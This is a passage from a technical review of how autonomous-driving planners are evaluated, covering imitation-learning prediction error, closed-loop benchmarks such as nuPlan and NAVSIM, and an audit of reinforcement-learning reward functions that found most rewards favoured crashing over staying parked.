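### Urban Driver: measuring the error while driving

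If prediction error misleads because every example starts from the human's position, one remedy is to let the network drive during training and measure how far it ends up from the human. Scheel and colleagues, then at Woven Planet, built a simulator that replays recorded traffic around a car under the network's control. Their loss is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t\lVert\bar p_t-p_t\rVert_1$$

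where p̄ is the human's recorded position and heading, and p is where the network's own earlier actions have taken the car. An early steering error now raises the loss at every later step. Because every calculation in the simulator is differentiable, the program can trace the later error back to the action that caused it. Each training run lasts 32 steps, and the first 20 don't count, so the measured part starts from situations the network got itself into.

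The training data was 100 hours of driving in Palo Alto, and the test set was 3,600 recorded sequences of 25 seconds each. In the table, an intervention is a collision or a sideways deviation of more than 2 m from the human's path, and a comfort failure is an acceleration above 3 m/s².

| Training method | Mean distance from human | Interventions per 1,000 miles | Comfort failures per 1,000 miles |
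|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1.57 m | 3,091 | 93,000 |
| Cloning with shifted examples | 0.74 m | 567 | 203,000 |
| Multi-step prediction | 0.46 m | 341 | 595,000 |
| Urban Driver | 0.42 m | 260 | 637,000 |

Multi-step prediction also lets the network drive during training, but doesn't trace errors back through the simulator. In this comparison, smaller deviations from the human trajectory were associated with fewer interventions. That is encouraging, but the two measures overlap, because a large enough deviation counts as an intervention even on an empty road.

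However, Urban Driver had almost seven times as many comfort failures as plain behaviour cloning, because the loss covers position and heading but not smoothness. A rough ride can therefore add very little to the loss. If the car switches between 1 cm left and 1 cm right of the human's path every 0.1 seconds, its position error is only 1 cm, but its acceleration is 0.04/0.1² = 4 m/s². The simulator also let the car move in ways that a real car can't, which probably inflated the failure counts.

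To fix this, the researchers added two terms to the loss, α times the acceleration and β times a measure of collisions, so someone again had to choose how to weigh comfort against safety. They tested these terms with a shorter warm-up, so the results aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Raising β from 0 to 10,000 cut collisions from 2,055 to 669 per 1,000 miles but raised comfort failures from about 205,000 to 509,000. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 cut comfort failures from about 10,000 to 3,300, and interventions were between 2,100 and 2,700.

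### Similar errors, different driving

Prediction error can be only weakly correlated with how well a model drives. Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 models in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested each on 25 trips through a town. The models controlled only the steering. Among the better half of the models, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of 0.39.

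Two of their models had similar prediction errors. One crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, and the other completed most of its trips. A brief but large steering error in a turn can cause a crash, but it hardly changes the average error over hours of driving.

Whether errors cancel out also matters. A car whose heading is wrong by 1° at every step has the same average squared error whether the errors alternate between left and right or are always to the left. If they alternate ten times a second, a car travelling at 10 m/s weaves by less than 2 cm. If they are always to the left, the car drifts 1.75 m over 100 m, which is enough to move its centre from the middle of a 3.5 m lane to the lane line.

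When Codevilla and colleagues added test images from cameras that point 30° to either side, which look like the view from a car that has turned off course, the correlation rose to 0.77. On the original images, two other error measures also did better than squared error. Plain absolute error reached 0.61, and a measure based only on whether the network steers left, right or straight reached 0.65.

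Those two improvements in the error measure did not carry over well to harder driving. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 models on longer routes with more complex traffic and scored them for infractions as well as distance completed. The left-right-straight measure had a correlation of 0.22. Their own measure, which gives more weight to errors where the network is uncertain, reached 0.69.

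Hawke and colleagues describe the correlation on real roads as weak too. Of their three main models, the one with three cameras had the highest prediction error (0.071, against 0.061 and 0.063) but went furthest between interventions, at 306 m. Across all nine models they tested, though, lower error went with longer distance between interventions, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.78. The networks with the largest errors were almost undriveable. Some of them made only two attempts at a route, so the exact correlation is uncertain. Prediction error seems to have been good enough to rule out bad models but not to choose among the decent ones.

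### Planning without looking at the road

Many camera-based planners competed for the lowest L2 error on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced AD-MLP, a small network with no camera or lidar input. It takes 21 numbers that describe the car's recent path, speed, acceleration and turn command. Its average L2 error was 0.29 m, lower than the 0.37 m of VAD-Base, a leading camera-based planner.

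A turn command taken from the recorded future helped AD-MLP. If the human driver moved more than 2 m to the left within three seconds, the command was "turn left". Earlier planners used the same kind of command, however. AD-MLP also had a slightly higher collision rate, 0.19% against 0.14%, but the difference is only two or three scenes out of 4,819. The collision check was so coarse that it flagged about 2% of the human drivers' own paths, none of which had ended in a crash. Zhai and colleagues called their model an "impractical toy" and expected planners with perception to be much safer.

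*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) removed the past path from the inputs because a human driver had produced it. Speed, acceleration, yaw angle and the command were still enough for an error of 0.35 m. Continuing straight at the current speed gave 0.83 m, a lower error than VAD-Base (1.25 m) and another well-known planner, UniAD (1.03 m), in versions without access to the car's speed.

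Li and colleagues then replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones. Its object detection collapsed, but its plans hardly got worse by the usual measures. When they set its speed input to 100 m/s, it produced wildly impractical trajectories. In this dataset, VAD's plans depended mostly on the car's reported speed.

The data explains a lot of this. About 74% of nuScenes is straight driving, where the human will probably do in the next three seconds what they did in the last three. Scenes where the driver has to react are rare, so failures in them can have little effect on the average error. Suppose a planner ignores a pedestrian in one scene out of 1,000 and has an average error of 10 m in that scene. That adds 0.01 m to its overall error, an eighth of the gap between AD-MLP and VAD-Base.

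Checking for kerb crossings revealed some of what L2 error had missed. The camera-free network's plans crossed a kerb line in 2.9% of cases, compared with 1.6% for UniAD with speed information and 8.6% for driving straight on.

A network that copies the car's past motion can fail completely once it has to drive. When Wayve's network received the current speed as an input, it learned to output the same speed, so a stationary car never set off. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a stop sign, where the network may learn to brake only when the car's recent path already shows braking. This works on recordings, because the human driver has already begun to slow down, but when the network itself is driving, it never starts to brake and the car drives through the stop sign.

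To fix this, both teams made the input unreliable during training. ChauffeurNet omitted past positions from half the examples, and Hawke and colleagues added noise to the motion features half the time. The network then had to find other cues, such as the stop sign itself. After this training, ChauffeurNet behaved correctly in all 20 test scenarios with a stop sign and all 20 without one.

### The nuPlan result

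In nuScenes, a planner with no information about its surroundings had matched planners that used sensor data. nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving, allowed a more direct test because it gives the same planner both an open-loop and a closed-loop score. The open-loop score measures how closely an eight-second plan matches the human's path. The closed-loop score rates 15 seconds of simulated driving on progress, time-to-collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, with heavy penalties for at-fault crashes and leaving the road. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

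Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues compared learned planners with hand-written rules in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023). PDM-Open is a small network that takes only the car's recent motion and the centreline of its route, so it has no information about other traffic. PDM-Closed uses no learning. It generates 15 candidate plans from five target speeds and three positions in the lane, simulates each for four seconds, scores them and picks the best. It follows other cars using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule from 2000.

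| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reacting traffic | Closed-loop score, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| Urban Driver, trained open loop | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| IDM | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 92 | 93 |

The planner that best predicted the human driver's path was among the worst at driving, and the one that drove best had nearly the largest prediction error. One reason is that the human may have chosen another lane. A planner that stays safely in the original lane then has a large displacement error even though it drives well.

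Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Hybrid by taking PDM-Closed's plan and letting a network adjust only the part more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's controller never uses that part, so the car drove exactly as before, but the open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84. When they let the network adjust the first two seconds as well, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the closed-loop score fell to 58.

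The copying problem also appeared in a version of PDM-Open without the centreline. Adding two seconds of past motion raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but cut its closed-loop score, in traffic that reacted to the car, from 51 to 38.

PDM-Closed had advantages that a real car wouldn't. The simulator gave it an exact map and error-free positions of other road users, and its scoring rule closely resembled the benchmark's. The planner also never changed lanes. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested both planners in rarer situations, such as jaywalkers and parked cars that block the lane. PDM-Closed's score dropped from 92 to 42, and PDM-Open's from 54 to 25. So the 2023 result is poor evidence that rule-based planning had solved driving. The finding about prediction error is more reliable, because PDM-Closed still outscored PDM-Open and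 the PDM-Hybrid experiment doesn't depend on how hard the scenes are.

### Left, right or straight ahead

Two further problems would remain even if the recordings were full of difficult scenes. The first, already visible in the 50 m bend, is that displacement error is the same whether a plan errs towards danger or away from it. Aich and colleagues give the example of a motorway merge, where moving left or right can have the same L2 error even though one lane has a car in it. A designer can penalise errors in one direction more, as DIVA's loss does when the plan is ahead of the expert, but that brings back a hand-set weight.

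The other problem is averaging. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a wide road, and human drivers pass 2 m to its left as often as 2 m to its right. For a plan that passes at a sideways distance x from the obstacle's centre, the expected squared error is

$$\tfrac12(x-2)^2+\tfrac12(x+2)^2=x^2+4$$

The loss is 8 m² for a plan that passes the obstacle safely on either side, but only 4 m² for x = 0, a plan that drives straight into it.

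More data doesn't help, because x = 0 is the true minimum and better training only gets closer to it. The problem also occurs with uneven splits. If 70% of drivers pass on the left, the plan with the lowest squared error is 0.8 m to the left of centre, which is still a collision if the car and the obstacle are each 1.8 m wide. Absolute error is a little better, because with a 70–30 split its minimum is at the majority's choice. With an even split, however, it averages 2 m for every x from −2 to 2, so minimizing it doesn't favour avoiding the obstacle.

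When human drivers act differently in the same situation, no single plan has zero prediction error. This limits the argument that perfect imitation would be as safe as the human driver.

The usual solution is to predict probabilities instead of one path. ChauffeurNet assigns each grid cell a probability of being the car's next position, so it can give high probabilities to the left and right and a low one to the middle. The car then heads for the most likely cell. This solves the averaging problem but not the others, as M0's collisions with parked cars show.

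### Does lower error ever mean safer driving?

Waymo's researchers returned to the question with a much larger experiment in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), and got a more favourable answer. Using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, they trained networks of one basic design, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, to predict the movements of up to eight road users at once. Like ChauffeurNet, the networks output probabilities, in this case over a fixed set of small movements.

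As the computing power for training (C) grew by a factor of more than 100, the prediction loss fell along a smooth curve. The researchers then adapted the networks to follow a route and tested them in 30-second closed-loop simulations. The number of failed scenarios η fell along a curve of the same shape:

$$\eta(C)\approx aC^{-b}+K$$

where a, b and K are constants fitted to the results, and K is the number of failures that more computing power would not remove. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They argue that earlier studies found otherwise because they compared planners with different architectures, sizes and loss functions. That is true of the nuScenes and nuPlan comparisons, and of the seven planners that Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared.

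A scenario counts as a failure if the car collides, or if it makes much more or much less progress than the human did. The curve combines all three conditions, so it doesn't show how far collisions alone fell. The two progress conditions measure resemblance to the human, so a network that imitates better should do better on them almost by definition.

A hand-set progress weight is also part of the system. At every step, the program samples 128 plans and picks the one with the lowest value of

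$$\frac1R\sum_j \text{ADE}(y_i,y_j)-\alpha\Big(\text{Progress}(y_i)-\frac1R\sum_j\text{Progress}(y_j)\Big)$$

where R is 128. The first part favours the plan closest to all the others, which avoids driving between two valid choices because the result is always one of the sampled plans. The second part adds a bonus for progress. Baniodeh and colleagues tuned α separately for each network so that all of them were about equally assertive. This makes the comparison between sizes fairer, but it means that prediction error alone did not decide how boldly the car drove.

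Smaller studies fit the same pattern. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that collisions and road departures of behaviour-cloned models fell as the training data grew, then levelled off at around 20,000 scenes. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which tests planners on more varied driving than nuScenes, AD-MLP had both the highest L2 error and the worst closed-loop performance. It seems that a network can't get a low error on harder scenes without visual input from the road.

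The two sets of results are compatible. When researchers enlarge a network and its training data, it tends to make fewer mistakes of every kind, so prediction error and crashes fall together. But a different design can lower prediction error through a shortcut, as AD-MLP did, without getting better at avoiding crashes. Prediction error is therefore a reasonable way to judge whether more data is helping a given planner, but a poor way to choose between planners.

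## Rewards for speed and distance, and the audit that found them unsafe, 2018 to 2025

Reinforcement learning lets a planner learn from crashes, which are rare in recordings of human driving. The planner drives by itself, usually in a simulator, and a reward function scores the results. This needs no recordings of human drivers, but someone has to write the reward function, which brings back the hand-set weights that imitation had mostly removed.

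Early rewards for driving typically gave the car points for speed or distance and took points away for crashing, and many included a term for staying in lane. In 2021, researchers audited a group of these rewards and found that most of those they could test scored a drive that ends in a crash higher than leaving the car parked.

### Three early rewards

Wayve used about the simplest reward possible. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, set the reward at each step to the car's forward speed and ended the attempt when the safety driver took over. Speed added up over time is distance, so the total measures how far the car gets without an intervention:

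$$R_t=v_t, \qquad \sum_t v_t\,\Delta t=\text{distance driven before the intervention}$$

The car was a two-seat electric Renault Twizy with one camera, on a 250 m stretch of private road. Its network started from random weights, and the program added noise to the steering and speed commands to make the car try different things. After 11 attempts, which took 15 minutes and covered less than 200 m in total, it drove the whole road without an intervention. A car that went straight at constant speed needed an intervention every 23 m.

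This reward has no separate penalty for an intervention. The car loses only the reward it would have received afterwards, which is worth about ten steps of driving at a steady speed because the training discounted later rewards by 10% per step. This is good enough on a quiet private road with a safety driver who takes over before the car hits anything. Without a safety driver, the same reward would score any drive that ends in a crash higher than staying parked.

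Kendall and colleagues also point out that the reward includes no destination, so the car could earn a high reward by avoiding hard manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain. They add that as the car improves, interventions become so rare that it has little left to learn from.

Crashes in a simulator are harmless, so rewards written for simulators usually have a crash term. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, used this reward when they introduced their simulator:

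$$r=\Delta d+\frac{\Delta v}{20}-2\,(\Delta s+\Delta o)-\frac{\Delta c}{50{,}000}$$

Each Δ is the change since the last step. d is the distance covered along the route in metres, v is speed in km/h, c is collision damage, and s and o are the shares of the car that overlap the pavement and the opposite lane.

The car that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained with this reward drove badly after the equivalent of 12 days of driving. With other traffic on the streets of the training town, it reached its goal in 7% of attempts, while a network that had imitated 14 hours of human driving did so in 83%. The reward-trained car hit another car every 0.58 km. These results are weak evidence against the reward, because the team had little computing time to tune a training method that is known to be brittle.

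Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020), in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, charged far more for a crash:

$$r=v-200\,[\text{crash}]-10\,[v>8]-[\text{out of lane}]-5\alpha^2-0.2\,|\alpha|\,v^2-0.1$$

Here v is speed in m/s, α is the steering angle in radians, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The constant −0.1 is meant to keep the car from standing still.

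The term 0.2|α|v² approximates lateral acceleration but penalizes it only weakly. At a fixed steering angle, v − 0.2|α|v² is highest at v = 2.5/|α|, so the term doesn't slow the car below its 8 m/s limit until the steering angle passes 0.31 radians, or 18°. For a car with a wheelbase of 2.9 m, that angle gives a turning radius of about 9 m. At 8 m/s, the lateral acceleration would be 7 m/s², far higher than in ordinary driving.

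The penalty for a crash is 200. The speed reward is at most 8, but the car earns it at every step, so driving at 8 m/s offsets the penalty in 26 steps.

### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues systematically examined rewards like these in a paper released in 2021 and published in a journal in 2023. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten of these closely and wrote to the authors for missing details.

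The audit has eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four is flawed, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | hints about how to drive, mixed in with the goal | 13 of 19 papers, and 2 more arguably |
| Preference order | a worse drive scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Indifference point | the reward favours driving even at an unacceptable crash risk | 9 of 9 rewards |
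| Learnable loopholes | bad habits that the reward encourages | one mild case |
| Missing attributes | outcomes that the reward leaves out | no count |
| Redundant attributes | the same outcome counted twice | no count |
| Trial-and-error design | weights tuned until the car drives well | all 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | no full account of reward, discount, step length and ending conditions | 9 of 10 papers |

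Tuning by trial and error probably explains why the audit found no spectacular loopholes, since designers would have noticed them and changed the weights. But weights tuned this way suit one training method, one simulator and one length of training. If the designer trains the final version for longer, or in a different town, nobody has checked what the reward encourages under the new conditions.

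### Crash halfway or stay parked

The check on preference order compares two imaginary drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose staying parked over a certain crash, so staying parked should have the higher return. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten rewards; the other came from a task in which collisions were impossible. The table gives five of the nine comparisons, along with the return for a drive that arrives safely.

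| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway, 2019 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Junction, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Crowd, 2019 | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. One of the seven was for a racing game, where this hardly matters. Only the junction and crowd rewards had the right order. (The appendix to the audit prints −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, but its own formula and final result both require about −2,342.)

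In the CARLA reward, the crashing car earns 500 points for distance and 3 for having reached 60 km/h, then loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the damage. Knox and colleagues assume that damage runs from 0 to 1. Dosovitskiy and colleagues mention a large penalty for hitting pedestrians, which suggests a larger scale, but damage would have to exceed 25 million for the parked car to score higher.

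All these returns are estimates. The auditors assumed a trip of 1 km where a paper gave too little information to calculate the length, and they ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it. Discounting makes the crash look even better under rewards for progress, because the progress comes first and the penalty last. With a discount of 1% per tenth of a second, the penalty for a crash 30 seconds ahead shrinks to 5% of its full value.

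The 2020 reward by Chen and colleagues was not part of the audit, but it fails the same test despite its 200-point penalty for crashing. A car that drives at 8 m/s for 250 steps and then crashes scores 1,775 points, while one that stands still for 500 steps, the maximum length of an attempt, scores −50.

### The indifference point

Getting the order right is not enough, because real trips carry a risk of a crash, not a certainty. Suppose a trip succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash halfway. The indifference point is the value of p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

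$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{arrive}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{G_{\text{parked}}-G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}}-G_{\text{crash}}}$$

A planner that succeeds more often than this gets a higher return by driving. To turn p into a distance, take the number of successful trips per crash, p/(1−p), add the half trip that ended in the crash, and multiply by the trip length L:

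$$\text{km per crash}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac12\right)L$$

With a reward of +1 per kilometre and −100 per crash, completing a 10 km trip is worth 10, crashing halfway is worth 5 − 100 = −95, and staying parked is worth 0. Driving and staying parked have equal expected reward when the probability of arriving is p = 95/105, or about 0.905. At that probability, the car averages 9.5 completed trips and one half-trip per crash, or (9.5 + 0.5) × 10 = 100 km.

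If staying parked scores zero, a reward that adds w per kilometre and subtracts C per crash breaks even at C/w kilometres per crash, whatever the trip length. A designer who sets w to 1 and C to 100 has therefore decided that a car that crashes every 100 km is just good enough to drive.

For the junction reward, p is 0.835, so driving has the higher return unless the car crashes on more than about one crossing in six, or once every 0.11 km. For the crowd reward, p is 0.962, which puts the threshold at one crash in 26 trips of 40 m each, or one every 1.02 km.

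Knox and colleagues compared such figures with police-reported collisions in the United States, where drivers aged 16 and 17 crash most often per kilometre. They estimated that being drunk makes such a driver 37 times as likely to crash. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of a drunk driver of that age. The strictest, the crowd reward, would still favour driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers.

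Those ratios imply about 2,000 km per crash for the drunk teenager and 75,000 km for a sober one. With a reward of +1 per kilometre, the crash penalty would have to be about 75,000 to require even a sober teenager's level of safety.

The comparison is rough because police reports miss minor bumps and crossing a junction is more dangerous per kilometre than average driving. But these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000, and accepting a crash on one crossing in six is indefensible even without the comparison.

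Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money as a possible way to choose the weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel were worth $1, a reward built on these figures would break even at one death per 11.6 million km. People outside the laboratory could then debate whether that rate is acceptable, which is hard to do with a weight of 1/20 on a change in speed.

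Other outcomes are harder to convert. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, lost time or a prison sentence. Distance is also difficult, because a taxi that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, yet the auditors much prefer the second.

### Goals and hints

Some terms in these rewards measure things that people don't want for their own sake. For example, a reward for staying in the middle of the lane works as a hint, because being there is usually a sign of good driving.

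Adding such hints is called reward shaping. Designers do it because the outcome they care about, a safe arrival, comes only at the end of a drive, and it is hard to work out which of thousands of earlier actions contributed to it. In the 19 papers, Knox and colleagues found penalties for changing lanes and for steering anything but straight, and a bonus for overtaking. These can do harm. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

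Real goals can conflict with safety too. A penalty for fuel use discourages acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. But fuel costs money, so saving it has value. If the weights are right, the collision penalty is so much larger that the fuel term has almost no effect on how often the car crashes, and the car gains more on one goal than it loses on the other. A hint may bring no such gain. A car that accepts a slightly higher crash risk to stay closer to the lane centre gives up safety for something that has no value in itself.

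The argument depends on the weights being right, and the indifference points suggest that they usually weren't. So in practice a badly weighted goal can do as much damage as a hint. Better weights fix the conflict between goals, but a hint can mislead at any weight large enough to have an effect.

There is a safe way to give hints. The designer assigns each situation s a potential Φ(s), which is higher the closer the car is to its goal, and pays the car the change in potential at every step. Without discounting, these payments add up to

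$$\sum_t\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\Phi(s_{\text{end}})-\Phi(s_{\text{start}})$$

If the potential has the same value at every ending, including a crash, then the hints add the same total to every drive from the same starting point. They can speed up learning, but they can't change which drive scores best. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, but none of the eight separated the hints from the goal or discussed a guarantee of this kind.

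The distance term in the CARLA reward has half of this protection. It pays for the change in distance along the route, so driving in circles earns nothing. But a car that crashes halfway keeps its 500 points, because the reward doesn't take them back at the crash. (Rewards built from PDMS do.)

Most of the eight papers also judged their cars by measures other than the return. If such a car crashes often, a reader can't tell whether it learned the reward badly or whether the reward itself led to unsafe driving. This practice seems to have continued. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys about 100 papers that use CARLA and lists success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and driving score as the most common measures.

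### Would a large penalty stop the car from moving?

Small crash penalties have a practical purpose. Early in training, a model crashes constantly. If every crash subtracts 75,000 from its reward and every kilometre adds 1, the model gets the highest return by staying parked, so it never learns to drive.

Knox and colleagues accept that a large crash penalty can keep a car parked, but they don't think this justifies a small one. Whether a penalty has this effect depends on how well the car currently drives. If the reward is +1 per kilometre, a car that crashes every kilometre scores higher by staying parked when the penalty is above 1, while one that crashes every 1,000 km will keep driving at any penalty up to 1,000. A penalty small enough to get the first car moving is therefore much too small for a car that drives better.

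They propose setting the true crash penalty at a level that people would accept on real roads. Training starts with a smaller penalty as temporary shaping and raises it to the true value as the car improves. Another option is to start from a network that already drives tolerably, which imitation learning can provide.

This reply is convincing in principle, but the auditors had not tested it and listed a demonstration as future work.

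### When waiting costs more than crashing

Designers also discourage standing still by penalizing the car for time, as the −0.1 in the 2020 reward does. This can go wrong when something blocks the road. A human driver would wait as long as necessary, but Abouelazm and colleagues explain that a trained car might drive into the obstacle, because the penalty for waiting keeps growing while the penalty for a crash applies only once. *Balancing Progress and Safety* opens with the same scenario, which is an illustration credited to the audit, not a recorded run. Readers can easily check the arithmetic against published rewards.

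If a reward function subtracts k for each second of waiting and C for a crash that ends the attempt, crashing gives a higher return than waiting whenever the remaining wait is longer than C/k seconds. The 2019 roundabout reward subtracts 0.1 every tenth of a second, or 1 per second, and 10 for a crash. A car stuck behind an obstacle with more than 10 seconds of its 50-second limit left therefore gets a higher return by driving into the obstacle.

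The crowd reward also subtracts 1 for each second, but it subtracts at least 500 for a crash, so crashing would score better than waiting only if the wait exceeded eight minutes. Because the crash penalty grows with speed, the car would then get the smallest penalty by hitting the obstacle very slowly.

A larger crash penalty only makes the tolerable wait longer. *Balancing Progress and Safety* traces the problem to penalties that apply only at the moment of contact and ignore the risky approach. Its reward drops the penalty for running out of time, makes a collision cost between 25 and 50 points depending on speed, and adds a penalty for risk:

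$$\text{risk}=\left[\left(\frac{|d_x|-c_x}{r_x}\right)^{m}+\left(\frac{|d_y|-c_y}{r_y}\right)^{n}+1\right]^{-4}$$

Here d is the distance between the car and another road user or obstacle, c is the distance at which they would touch, and r is the clearance the car should keep. Each is measured lengthways (x) and sideways (y). The exponents m and n are 2 or 4, depending on which direction matters more.

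The program calculates this twice, first with fixed clearances of 2 m lengthways and 0.5 m sideways, then with clearances that depend on speed. The speed-dependent version comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of worst-case rules for safe gaps. This version assumes that the car accelerates as hard as it can for a reaction time of 0.3 s and then brakes at only 4 m/s². At 6 m/s, the clearance to a stationary obstacle is 9.7 m. Based only on the distance ahead, the penalty is 0.06 at that gap, 0.41 at half of it and 1 at contact. For crossing traffic, the program uses time-to-collision instead and penalises anything under seven seconds.

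The researchers trained cars on three versions of the reward and tested them in CARLA at three unfamiliar junctions without traffic lights. The table gives results for traffic at 50%, 75% and 100% of the maximum density.

| Reward | Collided | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic rules and progress | 42.5 / 55.6 / 61.9% | 23.2 / 17.7 / 16.7% | 34.2 / 26.6 / 21.2% |
| The same plus lane position, target speed and comfort | 35.5 / 53.9 / 62.7% | 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.0% | 64.0 / 45.5 / 36.3% |
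| All of these plus risk | 19.6 / 30.5 / 38.8% | 7.3 / 8.9 / 12.8% | 73.1 / 60.6 / 48.4% |

Adding the risk term cut collisions from an average of 51% of attempts to 30%. More cars also reached the goal, so the drop didn't come from cars staying still.

But the share that left the road rose from almost zero to about 10%, which offsets nearly half of the gain. The paper calls this a necessary trade-off, which is hard to accept because its reward penalises leaving the road at least as heavily as any collision. More likely, because the risk term penalises the danger from other vehicles at every step, the cars learned to swerve away from them and sometimes left the road as a result.

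The experiment also does not resolve the original problem. Almost no attempt ran out of time under any of the three rewards, so the cars were rarely stuck for long. The new reward still penalizes waiting through its target-speed term. By the published weights, a stationary car loses 0.125 points per step, so in 200 steps it loses as many points as it would in the gentlest possible collision.

The tolerance for risk that the audit criticised also remains. Arriving in the right lane position earns 50 points, and a collision at top speed loses 50. Ignoring points gained or lost along the way, a car that crashes at top speed on half its trips and arrives in position on the other half would score the same on average as one that stays parked.

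## Composite driving scores, 2021 to 2026

Every team in the audit by Knox and colleagues wrote its own reward function. Since 2021, researchers have increasingly compared planners on public benchmarks that score every planner with the same formula. To compute the main score on these benchmarks, a program simulates the plan, checks it for collisions and road departures, and awards points for progress, comfort and keeping clear of other road users. The score doesn't measure how closely the plan matches the human driver's.

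In these composite scores, a crash sets the score for that scene to zero, no matter how much progress the car makes. But training and ranking use the average over many scenes, so extra progress in some scenes can still make up for crashes in others. Planners that score close to human drivers on the NAVSIM benchmark also fail most ordinary turns when they have to drive by themselves in simulation.

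### nuPlan's closed-loop score

nuPlan, the simulator in which the rule-based planner PDM-Closed beat learned planners in 2023, began as an alternative to displacement error. Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021), in *nuPlan*, argued that L2 errors can't evaluate long-term planning fairly. The documentation for the 2023 nuPlan challenge, *nuplan-devkit* (patk, 2023), describes a closed-loop score of this form:

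$$G_{\text{collision}}\,G_{\text{road}}\,G_{\text{direction}}\,G_{\text{moving}}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{progress}+4\,\text{speed limit}+2\,\text{comfort}}{16}$$

Each G is a gate:

- **Collision:** 0 for an at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, and 0.5 for a single collision with an object such as a traffic cone.
- **Road:** 0 if any corner of the car goes more than 0.3 m outside the mapped drivable area.
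- **Direction:** 0.5 if the car travels more than 2 m against the traffic within one second, and 0 if it travels more than 6 m.
- **Moving:** 0 if the car makes no more than 20% of the human driver's progress.

In the weighted average, the time-to-collision (TTC) term is 1 if the value stays above 0.95 s and 0 otherwise. Progress is the car's distance along the human driver's route as a share of the human's own, up to a maximum of 1. The speed-limit term falls gradually and reaches zero when the car averages 2.23 m/s (5 mph) over the limit. Comfort is 1 only if the whole drive stays within all of these limits, which nuPlan's developers took from recordings of expert drivers:

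| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Forward acceleration | 2.40 m/s² |
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Forward jerk | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Total jerk | 8.37 m/s³ |
| Rate of turn | 0.95 rad/s (54° per second) |
| Change in rate of turn | 1.93 rad/s² |

Because of the moving gate, a car that stays put in a scene where the human drove on scores 0, the same as a car that hits a pedestrian. Even so, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) concludes that nuPlan's metrics reward conservative driving, because a planner that avoids collisions and stays on the road can outscore one that tries to drive like a human.

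### How NAVSIM scores a four-second plan

A closed-loop test of a camera-based planner needs new images for every position the car reaches, and these are slow to produce and often unrealistic. Dauner and colleagues avoided this in NAVSIM by using real sensor data and asking for only one plan per scene. The planner receives camera images and lidar data, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command such as "left". The command comes from the map, so unlike the command in nuScenes, it doesn't reveal what the human driver did next. A controller then steers a simple model of a car along the four-second plan while other road users move as they did in the recording, and a program scores the resulting motion.

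The score, PDMS, is a simplified version of nuPlan's:

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC (no at-fault collision) and DAC (drivable area compliance) are the gates. EP measures the car's progress, and C measures comfort using the same limits as nuPlan.

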